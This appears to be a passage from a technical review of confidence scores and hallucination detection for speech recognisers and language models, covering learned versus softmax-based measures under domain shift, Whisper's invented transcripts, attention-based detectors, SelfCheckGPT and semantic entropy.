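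Among the 200 telephone-call utterances with the highest softmax confidence, 115 contained an error. When the learned measure chose the 200, the count fell to 46, and with the adapted version it fell to 34. Adaptation still helped when the recogniser itself had already trained on untranscribed audio from the new domain, though on the calls the gain in precision-recall area shrank from 8.6 points to 3.2.

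Pseudo-transcriptions can also produce wrong labels. If a speaker says "qubit" and the recogniser writes "cubit" both with and without masking, the two transcripts agree and the word is labelled correct. Training on such labels teaches the confidence measure to give high scores to mistakes the recogniser makes consistently. Li and colleagues warn that very different acoustic conditions or speaking styles could make the labels poor. The calls benefited more than the talks, even though more than a quarter of their words were wrong, so fairly inaccurate pseudo-transcriptions can still be useful. At the error rates above 60% found for severe dysarthria, most of the words in the pseudo-transcriptions would be wrong, and the method would be much riskier.

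### Getting more from softmax

The raw softmax score is a weak baseline to compare with a trained network. Oneață and colleagues looked for a stronger posterior-based score by varying what they measured for each token and how they combined token scores into word scores.

One option was the log probability of the most likely token. The other was negative entropy, Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary, which also reflects how the remaining probability is spread. If the top token has a probability of 0.6 and a single other token has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If 400 other tokens have 0.001 each, the entropy is 4.43 bits, although the log probability of the top token is the same.

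Both need a rule for combining token scores into a word score. Across four test sets, adding the token scores or taking the lowest worked significantly better than averaging them. Words with more tokens were wrong more often, and averaging discards the number of tokens. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a recogniser for lectures and interviews, likewise found that the sum and the minimum beat the mean for Whisper's log probabilities.

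Without tuning, log probability generally worked better than summed entropy. With a fitted temperature, a constant that divides every log probability before normalisation, summed entropy did better on TED talks, with an AUROC of 83.5% against 81.1%.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, raised the first figure to 85.5% when the resulting probabilities were averaged over 64 runs. Averaging the probabilities of four separately trained recognisers also helped, but these had trained for less time and started from a lower AUROC.

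Tuning therefore gained almost 8 points over untuned entropy, and about 5 over the best untuned log-probability score. It required labelled TED talks, but only to fit the temperature and the final score's scale and shift. Li and colleagues compared their learned measures only with plain softmax, so some of the lead they report on TED talks might disappear against a tuned score. The two groups used different recognisers and metrics, so their results can't be compared directly.

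### When token labels are wrong

Tokens cause a separate problem for learned measures, because the same word can be split in several ways. In an example from *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021), the recogniser writes "morning" as "mor" and "ning", while the reference splits it into "morn" and "ing". Aligning the tokens marks both of the recogniser's tokens as wrong, although the word is right.

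Qiu and colleagues label words instead of tokens. Their network scores each word at its last token, using attention to include the features of the word's earlier tokens. On voice searches it reached an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.885 for a similar network trained on token labels. Adding eight candidate transcripts as input raised this to 0.941. Part of that gain presumably comes from information about which words the candidates share, the same evidence that made N-best lists useful in 1997. *Word-level confidence estimation for RNN transducers* (2021) uses a simpler method, which labels every token in a wrong word as wrong and averages the predicted scores.

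Softmax scores have a related problem. *Pisets* notes that Whisper divides the probability of the spoken word "cat" among "cat", "Cat" and the two-token version "C" plus "at". The probability of "ship" was split between two copies in the same way in the lattice example, but here there is no lattice in which to pool the probabilities.

Qiu and colleagues also tested on 10,000 synthesised sentences containing place names that were rare in the recogniser's audio training data. The network with eight candidates had an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.882 for softmax. This gap was less than half the gap on ordinary voice searches.

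### Larger shifts

Jia and Van hamme tested four learned confidence measures on volunteer recordings from Common Voice. The recogniser, which was trained on audiobooks, got 45.8% of the words wrong. Softmax ranked words better than any of the learned measures, with an AUROC of 0.792 against 0.772 to 0.783. The learned measures were better calibrated, but their NCE was still negative, from −0.327 to −0.198, compared with −0.485 for softmax.

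The shift to unfamiliar material alone can't explain why softmax ranked words better than the learned measures, because it also did so on clean audiobooks, scoring 0.931 against at most 0.912. Three of the learned measures were adaptations of earlier designs, with at most about 100,000 parameters, and larger ones might have done better.

Retraining the four confidence measures on 20,000 transcribed Common Voice utterances from the new domain, with the recogniser unchanged, gave all of them a positive NCE. The best was the researchers' own measure, which uses only scores and ranks from the search. Its AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.891 and its NCE from −0.198 to 0.412. Two of the others still ranked words slightly worse than softmax, so labelled data fixed calibration more reliably than ranking.

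Plain softmax scores also become unreliable in heavy noise. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested Whisper on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels, excluding transcripts that looked invented. Word errors rose quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but the scores fell along with accuracy, so calibration stayed fairly stable until the noise was roughly three to ten times as powerful as the speech. At the worst levels, with noise more than 30 times as powerful, 22.4% of all tokens were wrong yet scored at least 0.7.

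Their repair applies a temperature only to tokens that a small classifier flags as probably overconfident. Over the noisiest half of the range, it cut ECE from 0.086 to 0.036, while the equal error rate barely changed, from 28.8% to 27.8%. At moderate noise levels it made calibration worse, doubling ECE from 0.038 to 0.076. It was trained only on very noisy speech, so moderate noise was a domain shift for it too.

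### Whisper as a judge of transcripts

Aggarwal and colleagues, whose feature-based module lost its advantage on several new corpora, also tried adapting a full copy of Whisper. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. The copy takes the audio and a finished transcript as input. They trained it with aligned right-or-wrong labels on about 1,700 hours of English Common Voice recordings, leaving the part that processes the audio unchanged. They then tested it on Common Voice and on the same eight other corpora as the module.

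| Measure | AUROC, Common Voice | AUROC, mean of eight others | NCE, mean of eight others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.862 | 0.752 | 0.124 |
| Feature-based module | 0.884 | 0.746 | 0.161 |
| Fine-tuned Whisper, smallest | 0.897 | 0.801 | 0.238 |
| Fine-tuned Whisper, large | 0.944 | 0.869 | 0.346 |

All the measures got worse on the new corpora, but the large fine-tuned model still beat softmax on all eight. On recordings of dinner parties, its AUROC was 0.898, against 0.694 for softmax. The small version beat softmax on only five corpora.

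Aggarwal and colleagues credit Whisper's original training on 680,000 hours of varied speech. The feature-based module was trained from scratch and may have learned patterns specific to Common Voice. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the small version of Whisper has 39 million parameters and the module has 96 million. But among the fine-tuned models, the large one was clearly better.

The large model also worked on transcripts from another company's recogniser without further training. Its AUROC was 0.938 on the harder LibriSpeech recordings, compared with 0.862 for that company's own confidence scores. A customer of a closed recogniser could use such a model without access to the recogniser's internals, but would have to run a second large network over all the audio.

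### Partly right words

All these labels treat "sheep" and "banana" as equally wrong when the correct word is "ship". *ASR Confidence Estimation using True Class Lexical Similarity Score* (Nagarathna, Raj and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with graded targets. Each target is the average probability the recogniser gave to the correct tokens, multiplied by the similarity in spelling between the recognised word and the correct one. "Sheep" and "ship" differ by two edits in five letters, so their similarity is 0.6. If the correct tokens had an average probability of 0.3, the target is 0.18 instead of 0.

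On Hindi speech from outside the training domain, a network trained on graded targets had an NCE of 0.192 and an ECE of 0.048, compared with 0.108 and 0.292 for a similar network trained on right-or-wrong labels. With a different type of recogniser on English audiobooks, ECE again improved, from 0.096 to 0.012, but NCE fell from 0.690 to 0.260. Training on graded targets leads the network to give middling scores even to correct words that were hard for the recogniser, and this lowers NCE because NCE counts every word as either right or wrong.

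The paper reports no ranking metric, but Jia and Van hamme tested the method on their own recognisers. On clean audiobooks, the method's word-level AUROC was 0.812 with one type of recogniser and 0.625 with another, compared with 0.929 and 0.908 for softmax. Plain softmax would therefore be better for finding errors with either recogniser.

### Scores for people and for machines

A confidence score with a good AUROC may still be little help to someone correcting a transcript. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, the nine systems had AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.87, yet roughly half the words they flagged had been transcribed correctly.

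Highlighting doubtful words didn't help the people in that study's editing test, who corrected transcripts while the audio played and couldn't replay it. When the software marked about 4% of the words, people were much more likely to change a marked word than an unmarked one, so the marks drew their attention, but often to words that were already right. Ten of the sixteen people who commented on the feature found it irritating. Highlighting might be more useful to editors who can stop and replay a doubtful word, which the test didn't allow.

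Confidence was a better guide to the accuracy of whole transcripts than of single words. The correlation between a transcript's average score and its word error rate was between −0.42 and −0.88, depending on the system, while the correlation between a word's score and its correctness was only 0.27 to 0.54. Qiu and colleagues used average confidence to decide which utterances a phone should send to a server. On sentences with rare place names, their phone-based recogniser got 17.9% of words wrong, and a larger system on the server got 9.7% wrong. Sending only utterances with an average confidence below 0.85 to the server brought the error rate to 9.6%, while 87% of ordinary voice searches stayed on the phone.

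## Recognisers that invent text

Most of the errors described so far are mishearings, such as "sheep" for "ship", which the sound of the speech explains. An end-to-end recogniser can also write a fluent phrase that resembles nothing in the recording. Speech researchers call such unsupported text a hallucination. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to mark any text with no phonetic correspondence to the audio. By that test, "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins" is a mishearing, and "Thank you for watching" during a pause is a hallucination.

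When a recogniser mishears a word, the right word often competes with the wrong one and lowers its confidence score. But if nobody is speaking, the right output is no text, so competition between words is a much weaker guide to whether the chosen word is correct.

### Why a decoder writes over silence

Audio without speech gives a decoder little basis for preferring one token over another, so its output depends mostly on patterns learned from its training text. The decoder could stop immediately by choosing the end-of-text token, but only if it was trained to do so for such audio. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) note in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* that large training sets often contain weak or machine-generated transcripts, from which a model can learn to match sounds with the wrong text. For example, a training video might end in silence while a caption thanks the viewers.

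Once the decoder has begun a stock phrase, it predicts the rest largely from the words it has already produced. Suppose that when transcribing background noise, it gives "Thank" a probability of 0.30, then "you" 0.98, "for" 0.90 and "watching" 0.99. Only the first word looks doubtful, and the average is 0.79. The later probabilities are high because the phrase is common, and that isn't evidence that anyone said it.

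Recognisers without such a decoder invent less text. In the CTC design, the network labels each short stretch of audio with a token or a blank, and silence should produce only blanks. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) compared a CTC recogniser with OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of urban sounds. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of them and the CTC recogniser for 13.52%. More than half of Whisper's outputs were the word "so", but 8.5% of its hallucinations were longer than five tokens.

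How often a recogniser invents text from audio without speech depends heavily on the test sounds and probably on the decoding settings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for one Whisper model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% for the same model, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that four more recent recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise files, while a model trained to recognise uncertain audio did so for 4.5%.

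Context can also override clearly audible speech. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) synthesised 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounded like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the plausible word in 153 of them. Qwen2-Audio, which attaches a much larger text model to Whisper's audio encoder, did so in 251. These errors are mishearings by the annotators' definition, but they show the same tendency towards likely text, and it was stronger with the larger text model.

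### From Whisper to other recognisers

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study of the problem. The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper transcribed most of this correctly in both runs, but added a sentence about softened butter in April and one about egg wash in May.

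Koenecke and colleagues used such disagreements between runs to find candidates, which they then checked by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the hallucinated transcripts, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as invented violence, health conditions or relationships. Comparing repeated runs is a simple posterior-based check, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it misses any hallucination that is the same in both runs.

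Pauses seemed to be part of the cause. On average, 41% of the length of recordings from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Mei, Choi and colleagues confirmed 56 hallucinations by Whisper in a follow-up on longer recordings, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2026), which used transcripts from October 2023. Of these, 53 were for speakers with aphasia. The share of silence again predicted hallucination, and edits such as adding seconds of silence induced more hallucinations.

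By December 2023, after updates, Whisper still hallucinated on only 12 of the original 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues found no hallucinations when five rival companies' services transcribed those recordings, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favoured the rivals, because the researchers had picked the recordings on which Whisper failed.

HALAS has since shown that the problem is wider. Barański and colleagues tested seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, on recordings of companies' earnings calls. All seven hallucinated, on between 21.4% and 43.8% of clips. These rates overstate how often the recognisers hallucinate in normal use, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

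On average, a recogniser's ten most common invented phrases accounted for 55% of its hallucinations. Searching transcripts for these phrases doesn't reliably detect hallucinations, because they include "you", "okay" and "thank you", which people often say. When Jasiński and colleagues flagged every Whisper transcript that contained a known stock phrase, the AUROC was 53.8%, barely better than guessing.

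### Hallucination under distribution shift

In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) measured how often recognisers hallucinate on different kinds of speech. They gave GPT-4o mini the reference transcript and the recogniser's output and asked it to classify any error. The hallucination error rate (HER) is the share of clips with an error that it classified as a hallucination. The table gives word error rate and HER, in percent, for three of the models, including HuBERT, which has no decoder that continues text.

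| Speech | Whisper large-v3: WER / HER | Qwen2-Audio: WER / HER | HuBERT: WER / HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 2.2 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 0.7 | 2.2 / 0.1 |
| Medical consultations | 19.2 / 4.5 | 25.5 / 22.8 | 32.2 / 12.0 |
| US Supreme Court | 18.8 / 15.4 | 35.3 / 37.1 | 30.2 / 20.4 |
| Conversational speech (VoxCeleb) | 15.5 / 7.9 | 47.4 / 32.1 | 21.3 / 2.4 |
| Meetings | 23.4 / 10.1 | 35.7 / 14.9 | 44.4 / 29.5 |

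Whisper's word error rate was almost the same on the medical consultations and the court recordings, but its hallucination error rate (HER) was more than three times as high on the court recordings. So a developer can't infer the hallucination rate from the word error rate. Atwany and colleagues also measured each dataset's distance from the audiobooks by comparing the models' average internal representations. The increase in HER had a correlation of 0.91 with that distance.

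Models like HuBERT reportedly tend to have fewer hallucinations relative to their other errors. The VoxCeleb recordings fit this well, since HuBERT got more words wrong than Whisper but had less than a third of Whisper's HER, while the meeting recordings show the opposite.

The labels may explain part of the correlation with distance. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of a sample of badly wrong transcripts, while two humans agreed on 71%. On deliberately distorted audio, HuBERT had a word error rate of 109.8% and an HER of 100%. HuBERT has no decoder to continue a sentence, so garbled text was probably labelled as hallucination. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect ordinary recognition errors becoming more severe.

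Even so, a rise from 0.3% to 15.4% is too large to attribute to labelling alone. The base rate for a detector can therefore change about fiftyfold between familiar and unfamiliar speech.

### What entropy catches on pure noise

Laptev and Ginsburg tested whether posterior-based scores could filter out invented words. They used a CTC recogniser and a transducer, whose predictions depend on the tokens it has already output as well as on the audio. On recordings of loud noise with no speech, each produced about 0.4 invented words per second.

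A filter that rejected everything would catch all the invented text, so the researchers first set each threshold to reject about 5% of correct words on the harder LibriSpeech audiobooks. They then applied the same thresholds to the noise.

The measure they recommend uses Tsallis entropy, which for a distribution p is

H = (1 − Σ p^α) / (α − 1)

with α = 1/3. Raising probabilities to the power of 1/3 increases the influence of unlikely tokens, so that one with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the sum. The score is therefore sensitive to a long tail of alternatives behind a confident first choice. Each word gets the confidence of its least certain token.

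This measure caught 37.7% of the invented words from the CTC recogniser and 38.6% of those from the transducer. For the CTC recogniser, ordinary entropy caught 40.5%, the best result in the study, and maximum probability caught 36.8%. So even the best measure missed about 60% of the invented words, and the more elaborate entropy hardly improved on the simplest score.

Performance on speech was also a poor guide to performance on noise. For the CTC recogniser, averaging the Tsallis scores gave the best ranking on the harder audiobooks, with an AUROC of 90.3% against 84.7% for maximum probability. But it detected only 33.4% of the invented words. With the transducer, ordinary entropy detected 21.0%.

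### Whisper's own warning signs

Whisper computes three numbers to detect failed transcriptions: the average log probability of the tokens, a compression ratio that rises when text repeats, and an estimated probability that nobody is speaking. Jasiński and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all three, using the HALAS labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 23.6%. Published results for other detectors imply that about 15% of the Whisper transcripts in the test set contained a hallucination, so flagging every transcript would have given an F1 of about 26%.

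The decoder's internal vectors were much more informative. A recurrent network that read them in sequence reached an F1 of 65.5% and an AUROC of 87.6% without a reference transcript. Glazer and colleagues likewise found that a simple classifier on these vectors could separate speech from non-speech perfectly at many layers. Whisper still wrote words for non-speech, even though its vectors contained the information that nobody was speaking.

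The threshold for such a detector, like other thresholds, may not suit new data. Barański and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the vector from one decoder layer, using HALAS, and tested it on speech mixed with other sounds. F1 rose from 53.1% to 72.4%, which they take as a sign that detectors trained on HALAS can generalise. But the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 46% of the new transcripts contained hallucinations, against 15% in HALAS, and a higher base rate alone raises F1. The same figures imply that the detector flagged about 32% of clean transcripts in the new data, up from 6%. With vectors from three layers, that share rose only from about 9% to 14%.

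### Attention as evidence

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) comes closest to testing posterior-based measures against learned ones on speech language models, which accept audio and answer in text. Its detectors use attention in Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, which each have about a thousand attention heads. At every step, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the audio, the user's instruction and the text written so far. The weights determine how much each part contributes to the head's output.

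During good transcription, some heads move steadily forward through the recording as the text advances. Waldendorf and colleagues show a Voxtral head that did this for a correct output but stayed near the start of the audio during a hallucination. They summarise each head's behaviour with four features:

- **Audio ratio** is A / (A + T), where A is the total weight on the audio and T is the total weight on the text already written. A low value means that the head relies mostly on its own earlier output.
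- **Audio consistency** is the correlation between the audio weights at one step and those at the step before. It rises when a head that should be moving through the recording gets stuck.
- **Audio entropy** is the entropy of the audio weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. It is high when attention spreads over the whole recording.
- **Text entropy** is the same calculation for the text input.

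The researchers average each feature over all steps, which gives one number per head and feature, for a total of 4,096 for Qwen and 3,840 for Voxtral. A logistic regression uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the output contains a hallucination. Because of the averaging, one invented word in a long transcript probably changes the features very little.

### Labels without listeners

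Training the detectors required far more labels than people could reasonably provide, so Waldendorf and colleagues tuned a rule to label outputs automatically, using 1,950 outputs they had annotated by hand, 142 of which contained hallucinations. The rule adds the word error rate to a score for how far the meaning differs from the reference transcript. If the total exceeds 0.7, the rule labels the output a hallucination.

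They chose a strict threshold, with a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 0.443. At those rates, the rule would find about 63 of the 142 hallucinations and label the other 79 as clean. The training data were 40,000 outputs for recordings of European Parliament speeches in four languages. The rule labelled 1,537 of Qwen's outputs as hallucinations, so if its recall was the same there, nearly 2,000 more went into training as examples of good transcription. In testing, if a detector caught a hallucination that the rule had missed, the catch would have been counted as a false alarm.

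The rule also depends on the reference transcripts, and the HALAS annotators often found errors in theirs. More importantly, the researchers tuned it only on English and German parliamentary speech, then used it to label telephone calls, where many utterances are short. In a two-word utterance, one misheard word gives a word error rate of 0.5, and a modest change in meaning takes the total past 0.7. So some of the "hallucinations" in the calls are probably ordinary mishearings.

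### Speeches and telephone calls

The posterior-based measures were mean token entropy and perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own tokens low probabilities on average. The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve, with hallucinations as positives. Detectors with fewer features use only the most influential or most consistently selected ones.

| Model and speech | Guessing | Better of entropy and perplexity | Learned, all features | Learned, 300 features | Learned, 99 features |
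|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, speeches | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| Qwen, calls | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 | – |
| Voxtral, speeches | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Voxtral, calls | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On parliamentary speech, which matched the training data, the learned detectors clearly did better for both models. In one German example, the speaker thanked a commissioner and then named a minister representing the Council, but Voxtral transcribed this as an address to the president and members of the Parliament. The output's mean entropy was 0.09, about average for these speeches, so an entropy threshold missed the error. A conventional opening is easy to predict in a parliament, much like "Thank you for watching" at the end of a video. The attention detector caught the error, giving it a probability of 0.64.

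For Qwen, the order reversed on telephone calls, with perplexity scoring 0.69 and the learned detectors about 0.60. About 21% of outputs were hallucinations, but the learned detectors flagged 67% to 79% and perplexity flagged 38%. Waldendorf and colleagues attribute the better results for entropy and perplexity to the noisy conversations, which made the models more uncertain. Mean entropy was about 0.30 on the calls, three times as high as on the speeches. Mishearings mislabelled as hallucinations would also have favoured these measures, since both respond to any recognition difficulty.

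Voxtral's detectors did better on the calls. The one using all 3,840 features scored slightly below entropy, but the one using 99 features scored above it, at 0.64 against 0.59. The researchers chose the 99 by training on five overlapping portions of the data with a penalty that removes weak features, then keeping the features that remained in at least four of the five runs. The full detector had only 1,178 labelled hallucinations to learn from, fewer than a third of its number of features, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns in the parliamentary data.

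Unlike the speech classifiers of 1997, these detectors did not take a posterior as input. Waldendorf and colleagues leave combining attention with entropy to future work, although it would be the natural way to keep entropy's benefit on the calls.

### Threshold or signal

Waldendorf and colleagues argue that Qwen's detectors failed on the calls mainly because the threshold no longer suited the data, while the attention features still carried information about hallucinations. The threshold certainly failed, since the published precision and recall imply that the detector with all features flagged about 2% of clean outputs on the speeches and 71% on the calls.

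Their evidence for the signal is that the precision-recall areas were about the same on both datasets. But hallucinations were about six times as common on the calls, so the same area represents much worse ranking. With t again the share of hallucinations caught, f the share of clean outputs flagged and π the base rate, the earlier formula for precision P can be written as odds:

P / (1 − P) = (t / f) × π / (1 − π)

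If the ranking stays the same, so do t and f, and the new base rate multiplies the odds on the left by the same factor at every threshold. For Qwen, π rises from 3.3% to 20.6%, which gives a factor of 7.6. The full detector's precision would then rise from 0.52 on the speeches to 0.89 on the calls, with no change in recall.

This also gives the area to expect on the calls, but only as a range, because the paper reports areas without the precision at every threshold. The calculation assumes only that the detector never ranks worse than guessing.

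| Measure | Speeches | Calls, if ranking had held | Calls, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 0.49 | 0.58–0.88 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, learned, all features | 0.58 | 0.66–0.91 | 0.61 |
| Voxtral, mean entropy | 0.44 | 0.51–0.81 | 0.59 |
| Voxtral, learned, all features | 0.69 | 0.73–0.92 | 0.55 |
| Voxtral, learned, 99 features | 0.66 | 0.70–0.91 | 0.64 |

Every learned detector in the table fell below its range, including the Voxtral version that beat entropy. Perplexity and entropy stayed within theirs, so they may have ranked calls as well as before. The threshold explanation is therefore only partly right. A new threshold would have stopped Qwen's detector from flagging most of the calls, but perplexity would still have ranked them better. Changes in what the automatic labels captured could explain some of the loss, but measuring how much would require hand-labelled calls.

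### From transcription to translation

The detectors trained on transcription did far worse when Waldendorf and colleagues applied them to speech translation, where the models turn speech in one language into text in another. Their area under the precision-recall curve was 0.15 for Qwen and 0.08 for Voxtral, compared with 0.05 for guessing. Mean entropy scored 0.25 and 0.17. The detectors flagged 90% and 84% of the translations.

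The researchers defined hallucination differently for translation. They labelled the 5% of outputs with the lowest scores on an automatic quality measure as hallucinations, and these would include translations that are merely bad. They acknowledge that the different labels may explain part of the failure.

Attention was still informative in translation, where detectors trained on labelled translations reached 0.44 for both models, well above entropy. However, these detectors relied on mostly different heads from those used for recognition. Among the 50 most influential heads for each feature, the overlap between the two tasks was between 8% and 32%, compared with about 5% by chance. Audio consistency had the largest overlap, perhaps because hallucination is more likely in either task when a head's attention stops moving through the recording. Different heads can also carry nearly the same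 information, so two detectors could use different heads and still rely on similar evidence.

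## Language model scores that need no labelled errors

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, as an end-to-end recogniser does, and anyone who can see those probabilities can turn them into a confidence score. Users without access to them can still sample several answers to one question and check whether they agree, or ask the model how sure it is. None of these methods needs answers labelled right or wrong. They are mostly used to detect factual hallucinations, often in answers the model gives without a document to consult.

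### Scores from a single answer

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer. For an answer s of L tokens to a question x,

log P(s|x) = Σ log p(token | x, earlier tokens)

Long answers get low probabilities even when they are right. A correct answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a sequence probability of 0.08. A wrong answer of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a sequence probability of 0.25 and would rank above it.

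Perplexity corrects for length by averaging:

perplexity = exp(−log P(s|x) / L)

The correct answer now has a perplexity of 1.05 and the wrong one 2.0, so perplexity ranks them correctly. But averaging can hide a single mistake in a long answer, such as a wrong date, as it did in speech recognition.

Token entropy, the other score familiar from speech recognisers, can be averaged in the same way. All three scores reflect uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about facts. For example, a model can give nearly all its probability to answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but split that probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris".

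### The same scores on speech and translation

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, tested such scores on both speech recognition and machine translation. They trained each model several times from different random starting points, six times for speech and ten for translation, and averaged the predictions. Such a group of models is an ensemble, and it yields an extra measure:

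disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

If two models are each certain of a different answer, each has an entropy of 0, but the average of their predictions has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms), all of it from disagreement. If both models are split evenly between the same two answers, the average still has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but none of it comes from disagreement. The disagreement is meant to measure what the models haven't learned, and the remaining entropy is meant to measure real ambiguity in the task.

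The prediction rejection ratio measures how quickly quality improves as the least confident outputs are replaced with correct references, a few at a time. It is 100% for a perfect ordering and 0% for a random one. Length-normalised sequence probability reached 66% to 72% on speech, even for meetings unlike the audiobooks used in training, but only 39% to 46% on translation. Token entropy did somewhat worse on speech, at 57% to 69%, and much worse on translation, at 26% to 28%.

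In translation, entropy picks up a lot of harmless variation in wording, because a sentence has many good translations while a recording has one correct transcript. The automatic translation metric may also account for part of the gap, because it penalises good translations that differ from the reference.

The two tasks differed more sharply on unfamiliar input. In speech recognition, sequence probability separated meetings from audiobooks with an AUROC of about 98%, and French speech from English audiobooks with over 99%. When the English-to-German translation models received French sentences, the AUROC was around 20%, far below chance. The models copied the French words into their output with high confidence, so French input usually looked safer than English. The best disagreement measure still reached about 80%. Malinin and Gales explain that audio carries information about the language,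 speaker, noise and recording conditions as well as the words, while a translation model receives only a string of tokens.

### Agreement between samples

Mark Gales, who had also worked with Kastanos and Ragni on confidence scores for closed recognisers, then studied closed language models with two Cambridge colleagues. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model that knows a subject will repeat the same facts each time it answers, while invented facts will vary. The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled each of the 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained something false.

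For each passage, SelfCheckGPT sampled 20 more and checked every original sentence against them. One version used a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies or contradicts another. Another prompted a language model to classify whether each sample supported the sentence. The version that needed the least computation found the word in the sentence that was rarest in the samples. This resembles acoustic stability, an older speech recognition measure that counts how often a word reappears in alternative transcripts.

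The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve, in percent.

| Score | False sentences as positives | Accurate sentences as positives |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average log probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's lowest token probability | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| Average log probability from another model (LLaMA) | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| Rarest word in the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 |
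| Contradiction with the samples | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Support from the samples, judged by a language model | 93.4 | 67.1 |

Token probabilities were clearly informative, but agreement on content worked better. Using another model's probabilities worked poorly, and with some models the results were close to guessing. Manakul and colleagues attribute this to differences in style, since a model that would have phrased the passage differently can assign a low probability to a common word.

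The test covers one kind of text from one early model, and its base rate of 73% is very high. But it shows that a customer who sees only text can do better than one who sees only the token probabilities of a single answer.

### Adding up answers with the same meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which uses sampling and ignores differences in wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined the method and tested it on more models.

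The procedure first samples answers to the question, ten in most of the experiments. It then groups the answers by mutual entailment, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The check includes the question because "Paris" alone isn't a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris." Each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group.

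The probability of a meaning c is the sum over its wordings, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

P(c|x) = Σ P(s|x), over answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x)

The 2024 version divides each answer's log probability by its length, then rescales the group totals so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "It is Paris" 0.25 and "Lyon" 0.45. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.07 nats. The two Paris answers have a combined probability of 0.55, so the entropy over meanings is 0.69 nats. Pooling them makes Paris the most probable meaning, even though "Lyon" is the most probable wording. The lattice example with "ship" and "sheep" had the same numbers and showed the same effect.

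Pooling answers by meaning is harder than pooling words in a lattice, because a program can check mechanically whether two edges carry the same word at the same time, but deciding whether two answers mean the same thing takes judgement. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled cases, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers said that a television service launched on 1 October 1998 and others just said 1998. The software put these in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain about a fact it had right.

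A lattice also covers a huge number of paths, while ten samples can easily miss an alternative answer. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists missed answers as one of two weaknesses of semantic entropy, along with the all-or-nothing grouping, which ignores partial similarity.

Finally, semantic entropy gives one score for the question, while a word posterior scores a particular word. In the example, the entropy is 0.69 whether the model prints "Paris" or "Lyon". The share of samples that agree with the printed answer is more like a word posterior, because it scores a particular answer.

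### How well semantic entropy works

Kuhn and colleagues tested a base model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, semantic entropy predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the distinct meanings among ten samples gave 0.79, since the samples had 3.9 distinct meanings on average for questions the model got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. On questions about a supplied passage, semantic entropy scored 0.77 and counting meanings scored 0.66.

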